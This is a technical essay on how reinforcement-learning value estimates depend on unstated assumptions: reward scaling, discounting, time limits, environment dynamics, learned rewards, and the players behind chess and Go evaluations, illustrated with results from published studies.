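DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned dozens of Atari games with the same training settings. The size of the rewards varies widely between games. In Pong each reward is 1 or −1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger updates to the network, and doubling the targets quadruples the updates to its lower layers, so settings that suit one game can ruin learning in another. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

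When rewards are clipped at 1, ten rewards of 1 count for 10 in total, while one reward of 100 counts for 1. A value function trained on clipped rewards therefore estimates how often the agent will score rather than how many points it will get, with later scores counting for less. The points cannot be recovered from its output, because clipping removed the size of each reward before training.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, introduced PopArt to replace clipping. It keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of the training targets and trains the network on (target − m)/σ. The estimate in real units is then σ × output + m. Changing σ and m would normally change every estimate at once, so PopArt adjusts the last layer of the network to cancel the effect. For example, if σ = 1, m = 0 and the output is 5, the estimate is 5.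 Switching to σ = 10 and m = 20 would turn it into 70. PopArt changes the weights so that the output becomes −1.5, and the estimate is still 10 × (−1.5) + 20 = 5.

With PopArt, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts, which clipping had made worth no more than pellets. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games, and across all 57 the median improvement was 0.4% and the mean 34%. It did worse in some games, such as Time Pilot. There the PopArt agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and starts the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. So clipping changed the task, but sometimes into one that was easier to do well in. *Return-based Scaling* similarly attributes its good results to the design of many Atari games, where collecting many rewards of any size is a sound strategy.

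The benefit of PopArt was clearer when one network had to learn all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a median of 101% of human performance without reward clipping and 110% with it. The same agent without PopArt scored close to 0% without clipping and about 60% with it.

By 2021 the most common approach to unclipped Atari rewards was to compress the values, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Agents such as DeepMind's Agent57 learned compressed values, with large numbers shrunk much more than small ones. Unlike clipping, this preserves the order of rewards, but it can change the agent's choices when results are random. With square-root compression, a certain 40 becomes 6.3, while an even chance of 100 or nothing becomes an average of 5. The agent would therefore take the 40, even though the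 gamble is worth 50 on average.

### Networks saved without their units

Running statistics are still in everyday use. The VecNormalize component of Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, rescales an agent's inputs, and optionally its rewards, by their running average and standard deviation. A network trained this way works in units defined only by those statistics, which the library stores in a separate file. Stable-Baselines3's *On saving and loading* lists the contents of a saved model, which include the network weights and the library version but not the statistics. The sample code in Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* contains the comment "Don't forget to save the VecNormalize statistics when saving the agent".

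People do forget to load the saved normalizing statistics. In *Trouble reproducing results*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Stephanehk reported that a downloaded agent for a simulated walking robot consistently scored about 1 instead of the expected 3,571. A maintainer replied that the normalizing statistics were missing. Stephanehk closed the discussion without confirming the fix, but the explanation is plausible because the user's code created new input statistics instead of loading the old ones.

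Unlike the input failure just described, losing the reward statistics is easy to miss. Suppose training divided every reward by 50, and the value network outputs 3 for a state that is really worth 150. The policy does not use the value network to act, so the agent behaves normally. The sample code turns reward normalization off after training, with a comment that it is no longer needed. But if someone uses the value network in a search, or compares its output with actual rewards, the 3 looks plausible but is too small by a factor of 50. If someone resumes training with new statistics that divide by 10, the correct target for the same state becomes 15, and the network has to relearn the scale of all its values.

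### What the discount does to a value

An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and 20 when it is 0.95. This quantity also roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent plans, and *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) uses it to define the horizon.

Unlike the reward scale, the discount can change which option is best. For example, it determines whether a reward of 20 that is 10 steps away is worth more than a reward of 50 that is 80 steps away.

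| Discount | 20 after 10 steps | 50 after 80 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18.1 | 22.4 | the later reward |
| 0.95 | 12.0 | 0.8 | the earlier reward |

The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.987. As with the step cost, the new value can't be worked out from the old one alone. At a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 18.1 could come from a reward of 20 after 10 steps or a reward of 50 after about 101 steps. At 0.95, the first is worth 12.0 and the second 0.3.

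The discount applies per step, so the horizon in seconds also depends on how often the agent acts. If the earlier robot with a two-second horizon acted 20 times a second instead of 10, its horizon would fall to one second, and the developer would have to raise the discount from 0.95 to 0.975 to restore it. In the Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues partly blamed a short horizon for PopArt's lower score in Time Pilot. With a discount of 0.99, their agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds.

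Developers still adjust the discount to suit the reward. The underwater-vehicle project reduced it from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the planning horizon relative to a bonus at the end of the route. A bonus 100 steps away is discounted to 37% of its original value at 0.99 and 0.6% at 0.95, so value functions from the two settings would assign very different values to the same position.

Several recent methods avoid committing to one horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate value function for each of several discounts and a second network that weights them in each state. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a single value network an extra input for the number of basic steps in each planning step. Because this input varies during training, users can later get a value at any time scale. *AdaGamma* (2026) trains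 a small network to choose a discount for each state, but a reader who sees only the value still cannot tell which discounts went into it.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) covers discounts that shrink by a factor that varies from step to step, such as hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. A weighted sum of ordinary discounts can approximate many of these schedules. If the policy stays the same, the matching weighted sum of value functions gives the value under the new schedule without retraining. Choosing the best actions is harder because, while an ordinary discount reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra step of delay, the proportion under a hyperbolic discount depends on how much time has already passed. The paper therefore requires elapsed time to be part of the state.

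Agents trained on short tasks can sometimes succeed at longer ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to reach nearby goals and tested them on distant ones. In a simple navigation task, agents using one type of value function reached distant goals almost as often as nearby ones. Results with neural networks varied with the architecture and the training objective.

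### When a timeout counts as an ending

Developers limit the length of episodes for practical reasons, such as restarting a simulation often enough to show the agent a variety of situations. The limit affects values through bootstrapping. On an ordinary step, the training target is r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. When an episode truly ends, the target is just r, because no more reward can follow.

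If a program treats a timeout as a true ending, the target for a state is the reward alone when the timeout occurs, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state on other visits. The network doesn't receive the elapsed time as input, so it learns an average of the two targets. For an agent that earns 1 at every step with a discount of 0.99, the correct target is 100, and the target at a timeout is 1.

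Pardo and colleagues worked this out exactly on their small grid, where the squares next to the goals had values of 49 and 19. Each episode started on a random square and lasted at most 3 steps. On squares further from the goals, a move was followed by a timeout one third of the time, so the learned value was

v = ⅔ (−1 + γ × v_next) + ⅓ (−1)

where v_next is the value of the best neighbouring square. With their discount of 0.99, this simplifies to −1 + 0.66 × v_next. The table applies it to squares at increasing distances from the 50-point goal, ignoring the other goal. An agent that can't reach the goal in time should stay still and earn 0.

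| Steps to the goal | Learned value | True value with 3 steps left | True value with 1 step left | True value with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 43.1 |

Beyond the first square, the learned value is wrong whether or not the time limit is real. An agent four steps from the goal cannot reach it in a 3-step episode, but bootstrapping has still passed some of the goal's value back to that square. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) proves that the minimum error of half the gap, described earlier for the step cost, also applies to remaining time. Two steps from the goal, the learned value is off by at least 23.7 either with 3 steps left or with 1.

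The resulting agent always headed for the nearest goal. This wasted moves when there was too little time to reach it, and it would also be a mistake without a time limit. On a square 2 steps from the 20-point goal and 5 from the 50-point goal, the learned values are 11.5 for the nearer goal and 6.9 for the further one. With unlimited time, they would be 17.8 and 43.1.

Training on complete returns instead of bootstrapping prevents value from propagating back from goals that are out of reach, but the agent still doesn't know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show this with the Last Moment problem. An agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. In a 10-step episode, jumping on the last step earns 1 in total and jumping on the first earns −8. State A looks the same on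 both steps, so an agent without a clock can't learn to jump only on the last one. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best policy is to stay in A, which is true for episodes of 3 steps or more. In a 2-step episode, though, jumping with probability 0.5 at each step in A would earn 0.25 on average.

They also trained agents on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. Several of the agents without it improved as fast as the others at first, then stopped improving. As an agent gets better at staying upright, more of its episodes last until the timeout, so more of its training targets conflict. Without discounting, the agents that lacked the time input often got drastically worse.

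Agents without a clock still often do reasonably well, which helps explain why the error went unnoticed for so long. Pardo and colleagues suggest that these agents may do well because the time limit is so long that they rarely reach it, or because the discount is small enough to hide the conflict. Something in the input, such as the distance travelled, may also reveal roughly how much time has passed.

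### Real deadlines and artificial ones

The right correction depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the value function needs the remaining time as an input and should count no reward after the deadline. If the limit exists only for training, the program should bootstrap at a timeout, using r + γV(s′) as on any other step.

In the Hopper task, an agent trained with a real limit of 300 steps and given the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance, then fall. This is the best policy for that task, but it would be a bad one for a robot that has to keep going. When Pardo and colleagues instead bootstrapped through the timeout, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. With a real limit, a fall just after the last step didn't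 affect the training target, but with bootstrapping it lowered the value of the final state and therefore the target.

Using the wrong correction brings back a hidden assumption. Bootstrapping through a real deadline makes the value function count rewards the agent can never collect. Treating an artificial deadline as real, even with a clock in the input, trains the value function to predict no reward after the deadline.

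The form of the clock also matters. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. The limit then becomes a fixed assumption, because ten elapsed steps look the same whether the limit is 20 or 1,000. They used remaining time, scaled to run from −1 to 1 over the episode. With a single training limit of 1,000 steps, the midpoint always means 500 steps left. If someone later sets the limit to 200 and rescales the clock to match, the midpoint means 100 steps left, but the network still outputs the values it learned for 500. A count of remaining steps would avoid this, at least for shorter limits, because the network would have trained on every count up to 1,000.

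Software made the two kinds of ending easy to confuse. Gym, a standard interface between agents and simulated tasks, used to return a single signal, "done", for both. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gym's successor Gymnasium, gives the usual mistake and its correction:

- incorrect: target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)
- correct: target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

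The "terminated" signal is 1 only when the task itself has ended. A separate signal, "truncated", marks a cutoff from outside the task. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that most users had treated the two as identical. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled them correctly. The developers chose to return five items instead of four, which breaks old code and forces its users to look at the problem. If they had put the extra information inside the old signal, existing code would have kept running and silently ignored it.

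The distinction is now widely accepted. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping through time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training on graphics processors, has this bootstrapping built in. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount is 0.99, another 459 steps bring the discounted sum of the missing rewards below 1.

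The same error still appears when researchers evaluate robots from recorded attempts. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes how a value function underestimates a robot's policy when an evaluator counts every attempt that ran out of time as a failure, including those that would have succeeded with a little longer. The paper reduces this bias by bootstrapping from the progress the robot had made.

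An agent that receives the deadline as input can still miss it if training leaves out what uses up the time. *Engagement Process* (2026) trained agents to decide how long to compute before acting, with each task's urgency among their inputs. Computing took time in one version of training and was instantaneous in the other. Agents trained on the instantaneous version overused the slowest mode and ran out of time when computing was no longer instantaneous. In the simplest task, the agent trained on the other version used that mode 21.2% of the time and never missed a deadline.

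## When the environment's dynamics change

The computing time that those agents failed to allow for is part of a task's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows each action. The physics around a robot, the legal moves of a game and the code of a simulator are all dynamics. They enter a value through the average over next states:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ P(s′|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. As with any other background constant, every value the network learns depends on P, even though P is not an input.

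In Frozen Lake, a standard small task, an agent crosses a grid of ice squares with holes in it. If the ice is not slippery, the agent always goes where it intends, and a square beside a hole is as good as any other at the same distance from the goal. Suppose the square to the right is worth 0.9, the one above is a hole worth 0, and the one below is worth 0.8. Ignoring the discount, moving right is worth 0.9. If the ice is so slippery that the agent goes right, up or down with equal probability, averaging these values gives (0.9 + 0 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.57, for the same move. The true value is even lower, because the 0.9 and 0.8 also assume ice that is not slippery.

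### How far a value can move

A result called the simulation lemma limits the error. Let ε be the total change in the transition probabilities from any one state. If 1% of the probability shifts from one next state to another, ε is 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and the other rises by 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1 that do not themselves change, the value of a fixed policy moves by at most

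γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 this is 99 out of a possible 100, as loose as the bound from Pettet and colleagues described earlier. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It lets another 1% of the probability go astray at every step, which soon amounts to more than all of it. They instead track the share of probability on which the old and new dynamics still agree, and this share shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2 per step. Their limit is

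1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

or 49.7 for the same numbers. No smaller limit is possible in general, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. An agent sits in a state that pays 1 at every step. Under the new dynamics, each step carries a 1% chance of dropping into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. The value falls from 100 to 50.3, just as if the discount had fallen from 0.99 to 0.9801.

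Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip lowers the value from 100 to 91. A simulator update that slightly changes friction or contact forces could therefore matter, even though the observations keep their format. Task names such as InvertedPendulum-v5 include a version number, and a saved value function is specific to the version that produced its training data.

Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that keeps the best policy for the old dynamics loses at most twice their limit under the new ones. This bound is 99.5 in the example, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to try to improve how simulators are trained, since better analysis of the gap won't help.

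In actual tasks, performance can fall much less than in the worst case, or nearly as much. Pettet and colleagues trained networks under one set of dynamics and tested them under others. In a pole-balancing task, a network trained at normal gravity still scored the full 2,500 when gravity roughly doubled, but only 22 when gravity was five times as strong as normal. They also tested tree search with and without an outdated network to guide it. The table gives average scores on Frozen Lake, where the best possible score is 1. All the training took place on firm ice.

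| Chance of moving as intended | Old network alone | AlphaZero search with an old network | Search without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

On the slipperiest ice, the old network cancelled almost all the benefit of searching. Search without a network may do so well there because the agent never slides backwards. It can aim away from a hole and let the sideways slips carry it towards the goal.

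In pole balancing, by contrast, the old network helped. At five times normal gravity, search with the old network scored 1,920 and search without one scored 779. An outdated evaluator can still help a search if it ranks the options correctly after the change, but if its ranking is wrong, searching with the correct rules doesn't prevent bad choices.

### Outdated values in agents that plan

An agent that learns a model of its environment should have an advantage when the environment changes, since it can correct the model and recalculate its values. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) tests whether such agents do this. Its environments have two end points, T1 and T2. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it without ending the episode.

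| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | anywhere |

Here a reward changes, but the difficulty is the same as with a local change in dynamics. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds a version in which the transition probabilities change too.

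In Phase 2 the agent can discover that T1 now pays 1, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. The question is whether it will head for T2 when it starts somewhere else. With a discount of 0.97 and no random moves, a state 10 moves from T1 and 12 from T2 has a value of 3.04 in Phase 1, from going to T1. After the change, its value is 1.43, from going to T2.

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planning agents on a grid. Each stored a separate value for every square. All three did about equally well in Phase 1, but only one adapted in Phase 2. That agent had a model that predicted one step ahead, and after each move it recalculated the value of a square chosen at random from the whole grid.

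Another agent had the same kind of model but recalculated only the value of the square it was on. In Phase 2 that square was always inside the zone, so the values outside the zone did not change. The remaining agent recalculated the values of random squares, but its model predicted two steps ahead from the current square and the next action. The old policy had chosen the second action in the training data, so outside the zone the model kept predicting the movements of an agent heading to T1.

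Both of these agents did worse in Phase 2 than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept following its completely outdated values to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the two planners' partly updated values led them to mostly move back and forth and collect nothing.

MuZero has a similar weakness. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the original version of this test, found that MuZero adapted much better than Sarsa(λ) in a simple hill-climbing task but still fell well short of ideal. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to the way MuZero trains its value network. MuZero stores the improved value estimate from each search alongside the state, and later trains the network towards a few steps of reward plus one of these stored estimates. In Phase 2, the stored estimates for states outside the zone still date from Phase 1, so replay keeps training the network towards the old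 values. Wan and colleagues inferred this from how the algorithm works and did not test it by changing MuZero.

Agents based on neural networks also have a problem with memory. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model from camera images, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted. When DreamerV2 kept its old experience, it was still overestimating the reward at T1 in Phase 3. Clearing its memory at the start of each phase let it learn the new reward at T1, but made its predictions for everywhere else completely wrong.

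A simpler agent did adapt in the hill-climbing task. It used a linear model in which learning about one state affects few others, and it planned from states sampled from its memory. A neural-network version of the same agent did not adapt. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a memory that discards old experience only near new observations.

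### Changes that nobody announces

Whether an agent notices a change depends partly on whether its outdated value estimates are too high or too low. Balloch compared DreamerV2 with PPO, a common method that learns no model of the environment, and with WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules. In one test, deadly lava became safe and opened a shortcut. PPO and WorldCloner adapted, but DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. In another test, harmless lava became harmful, and DreamerV2 adapted fully. These results are averages over only three runs, but the pattern makes sense. An agent that overrates lava steps into it and discovers the error, while one that underrates lava avoids it, so its error can last indefinitely.

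Values can also stay too high in places the agent no longer reaches. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) show this in *Space-Sampled Value Decay* with a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill while its engine gradually loses power. To correct the values, they pick states at random during training and pull those states' values towards a baseline such as 0. The agent keeps updating the values of states it still visits, while the other values drift to the baseline.

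The remedy improved on the underlying algorithms in all six test environments, three with changing dynamics and three with changing rewards. PPO, which discards old experience anyway, had the highest average return in three of the six. The remedy requires a way to generate plausible states, which is easy for a robot's joint angles and hard for images. The right baseline also depends on the reward scale.

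*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the most extensive recent test, introduces more than 200 variations of Atari games, some with simplified dynamics. Trained agents largely failed on changes that people typically find trivial. The variations also include new colour schemes, and falling scores alone don't show whether an agent misread the screen, misjudged the position or repeated a fixed habit.

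### Rewards that contain the dynamics

A reward function is supposed to define the task independently of the environment's dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, is appealing for this reason. If a robot loses a leg, the expert's movements are no longer useful, but the expert's goal should still be. However, learned rewards often contain part of a value function, which depends on the dynamics of the training environment.

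Developers sometimes add a shaping term to a reward to speed up learning:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state. Over a run, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next after discounting. In an endless run with bounded Φ, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The term is therefore harmless, and it is harmless under any dynamics, because it uses the state that actually came next.

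That changes if the learned reward depends only on the state and the action. It then has to contain an average over next states:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward now depends on P. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states and no discount. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning to S gives a reward of 1 from A and −1 from B. If Φ is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B, shaping moves the reward earlier, so the agent receives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and nothing for returning. The best policy stays the same. The table shows the reward for a full round trip before and after the destinations of the two actions are swapped.

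| Action at S | True reward | Shaped using the state reached | Shaped and stored by state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, original | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a, swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| b, swapped | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the swap, an agent trained on the stored reward always chooses *a*. It records a gain of 1 per round trip but actually loses 1. Demonstrations from the original environment cannot reveal the problem, because the expert behaves identically under all three rewards.

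### Separating the reward from the value

Fu and colleagues tried to remove the dynamics with a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. One network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to fool it. Without restrictions, the network's score converges on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. With deterministic dynamics the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), a shaped reward in which Φ is the value function itself. AIRL therefore splits the score into

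g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Since g depends only on the current state, h has to account for the shaping. After training, the developer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tested whether a reward learned in one environment could train a new agent in another with different dynamics. In small random environments with 16 states, a reward that depended only on the state led to the best possible behaviour under new transition probabilities. A reward that also depended on the action did little better than acting at random. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old, now-blocked route.

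The hardest test used a four-legged robot with two legs disabled and shrunk. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, while the alternative methods failed to move it forward. The crawling robot scored 130, only 41% of the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward requires deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. Such a reward cannot penalize the energy an action uses. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose dynamics stayed the same, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could also depend on the action.

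The proof also requires that the training dynamics link all states through shared predecessors. A chequered grid where every move is between a black square and a white one fails this condition. A state-only reward could include a bonus on white squares and a matching penalty on black ones. The two would cancel as long as the agent alternated colours, but if new dynamics let it stand still, it could stay on a white square and collect the bonus at every step.

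Even when the conditions hold, the recovered reward can differ from the true one by a constant. This matters if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, as in the earlier example of the short and long routes.

Fu and colleagues also state that a reward robust to all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because a true reward plus a shaping term computed from the actual next state is equally robust. Their proof uses only a reward defined on state and action. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, also consider the state-only requirement too strict. Their method lets the reward depend on actions, but through a compressed representation trained to keep as little information about the dynamics as possible.

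### A reward that assumed one goal

A learned reward function can also depend on what its training environment happened to contain. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The grid always had exactly one goal, in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network learned from the true rewards, which is easier than learning from demonstrations or human judgements, and its predictions closely matched those rewards.

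But the network had instead learned to output a reward of about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 when one was. The agent covered the goal block when it reached it, so no goal was visible at that point. Michaud and colleagues suspected this from a map of the pixels that most affected the output, and confirmed it by editing the images. With the goal removed, the output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals, it was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

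Surprisingly, agents trained on this reward in a two-goal world did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's scores were clearly wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, but the agents still behaved correctly because reaching a goal scored higher. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would no longer hold if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to it.

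Another hidden assumption appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied on the score display. Hiding the display made its predictions much noisier, but an agent trained on them still performed somewhat comparably. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead.

### Chess with other rules

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They trained a new network from scratch for each set of rules instead of reusing the one from ordinary chess. Each network was trained for a million steps with the same settings.

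They estimated piece values by fitting a simple formula based on piece counts to the results of 10,000 fast games per variant. The table gives some of these values, with a pawn counting as 1. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns can move one square sideways in addition to their usual moves. In Stalemate=win chess, leaving the opponent with no legal move but not in check is a win instead of a draw.

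| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

By these figures, giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material in ordinary chess and gains 0.2 in Pawn-sideways chess. An evaluator trained on ordinary chess would probably reject this trade, which AlphaZero often made in the variant. The same starting position also has a different value under different rules. In the fast games, White scored 51.8% in ordinary chess and 56.8% in Torpedo chess.

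Stalemate=win is the closest chess equivalent to a change of komi, because the legal moves stay the same and only some results change. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, judged that the variant had little effect on openings and middlegames and mainly changed the evaluation of certain endgames. A network trained on ordinary chess would therefore probably play most of a game normally but misjudge endgames that depend on stalemate.

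Tomašev and colleagues did not test this, but they compared the opening moves favoured by the ordinary network and by the networks for the variants. When pawns can move only one square at a time, the specialised network gave 60% of its preference to four opening moves, while the ordinary network gave those moves 13%.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a standard network on unfamiliar chess, but this network was a policy that chose moves without scoring positions. They trained it on the preferred moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. In ordinary test positions, all the network's moves were legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. In starting positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, 96% were legal and 23% matched. Part of the drop in matches is harmless because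 an opening offers many good moves, and 89% of the network's choices were still among Stockfish's top ten, compared with 94% in ordinary positions.

On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network had largely kept the rules of movement but lost the ability to pick good moves. A program can detect an illegal move immediately, but that check doesn't flag weak moves that are legal.

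Hand-written programs also contain fixed assumptions about the goal. In Horde, another variant in the study, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Stockfish cannot play Horde because Black's aim is not checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports variants.

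## The players or solvers that an evaluation assumes

The rules of a game determine which moves are legal, but the value of a position also depends on which legal moves the players choose. A player's own choices affect the value through the policy π. The opponent's choices also affect it, and to the player they work just like dynamics because they help determine the next position.

Suppose White makes a threat that Black can meet with only one reply. If Black finds it, the chances are even, and if not, White wins. If Black finds the reply with probability q, White's chance of winning is

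(1 − q) + 0.5q = 1 − 0.5q

This is 51% against an expert who finds the reply 98% of the time and 80% against a beginner who finds it 40% of the time.

A network trained on game results learns this average for whoever played the games, so its scores assume those players' strength and habits. In self-play, the scores also assume an even match because the same program plays both sides. In AlphaGo's self-play games, the policy network chose moves without any search, so the value network learned from weaker players than the program that later used it.

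### The right komi and the wrong players

The multi-komi network that Wu and colleagues trained gives Black a 63% chance of winning from an empty board at a komi of 0.5. This estimate accounts for the komi but assumes equal players. In the human games they had collected at that komi, White was often one rank stronger, and Black won only 39.88%.

This is why the network trained only at 7.5 did better early in these games. Its 50% for Black is closer to 39.88% than 63% is. Its wrong komi made its estimate of Black's chance too low and its assumption of equal players made it too high, so the two errors partly cancelled. By Wu and colleagues' measure, its error was about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for the network with the right komi. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on opening positions would have picked the one with the wrong komi.

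The difference in rank may not explain the whole gap of 23 points. Evenly matched amateurs also make mistakes that the self-play network didn't, and those could make a lead of a few points less decisive. The human results don't separate the two effects. Both matter less as the game goes on, because players have fewer moves left to get wrong. This helps explain why the network with the right komi was the more accurate one later.

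### What a chess score of +1.00 means

Chess programs traditionally give their evaluations in pawns, so +1.00 means White is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn. Stockfish's evaluation lost its direct connection to material when a neural network began to compute it, so its developers redefined the unit in November 2022. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a page from a site that tests each new version of Stockfish, +1.00 now means that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning from the position against itself, with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move.

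Stockfish's developers refit the evaluation scale as the program changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a fit to about two million games played in August 2026, all between versions of nearly equal strength. Afterwards, a position that used to show about +0.78 showed +1.00, although Stockfish's play did not change. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* records an earlier update that moved the scale the other way, so that +1.00 became about +0.89.

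In the 2026 fit, the chance that Stockfish wins from a score of x is roughly

1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2))

The table compares this with a formula that the chess site Lichess bases on human games, as quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*. Expected scores count a draw as half a win.

| Displayed score | Stockfish's chance of beating itself | Stockfish's expected score | Expected score by the Lichess formula |
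|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 54% | 55% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| 1.50 | 92% | 96% | 63% |
| 2.00 | 99% | nearly 100% | 68% |

The thread's author was unsure which version of the unit Lichess uses, so the rows may not line up exactly. Still, the difference at +2.00 is large. Stockfish almost always wins from there, while human players often don't.

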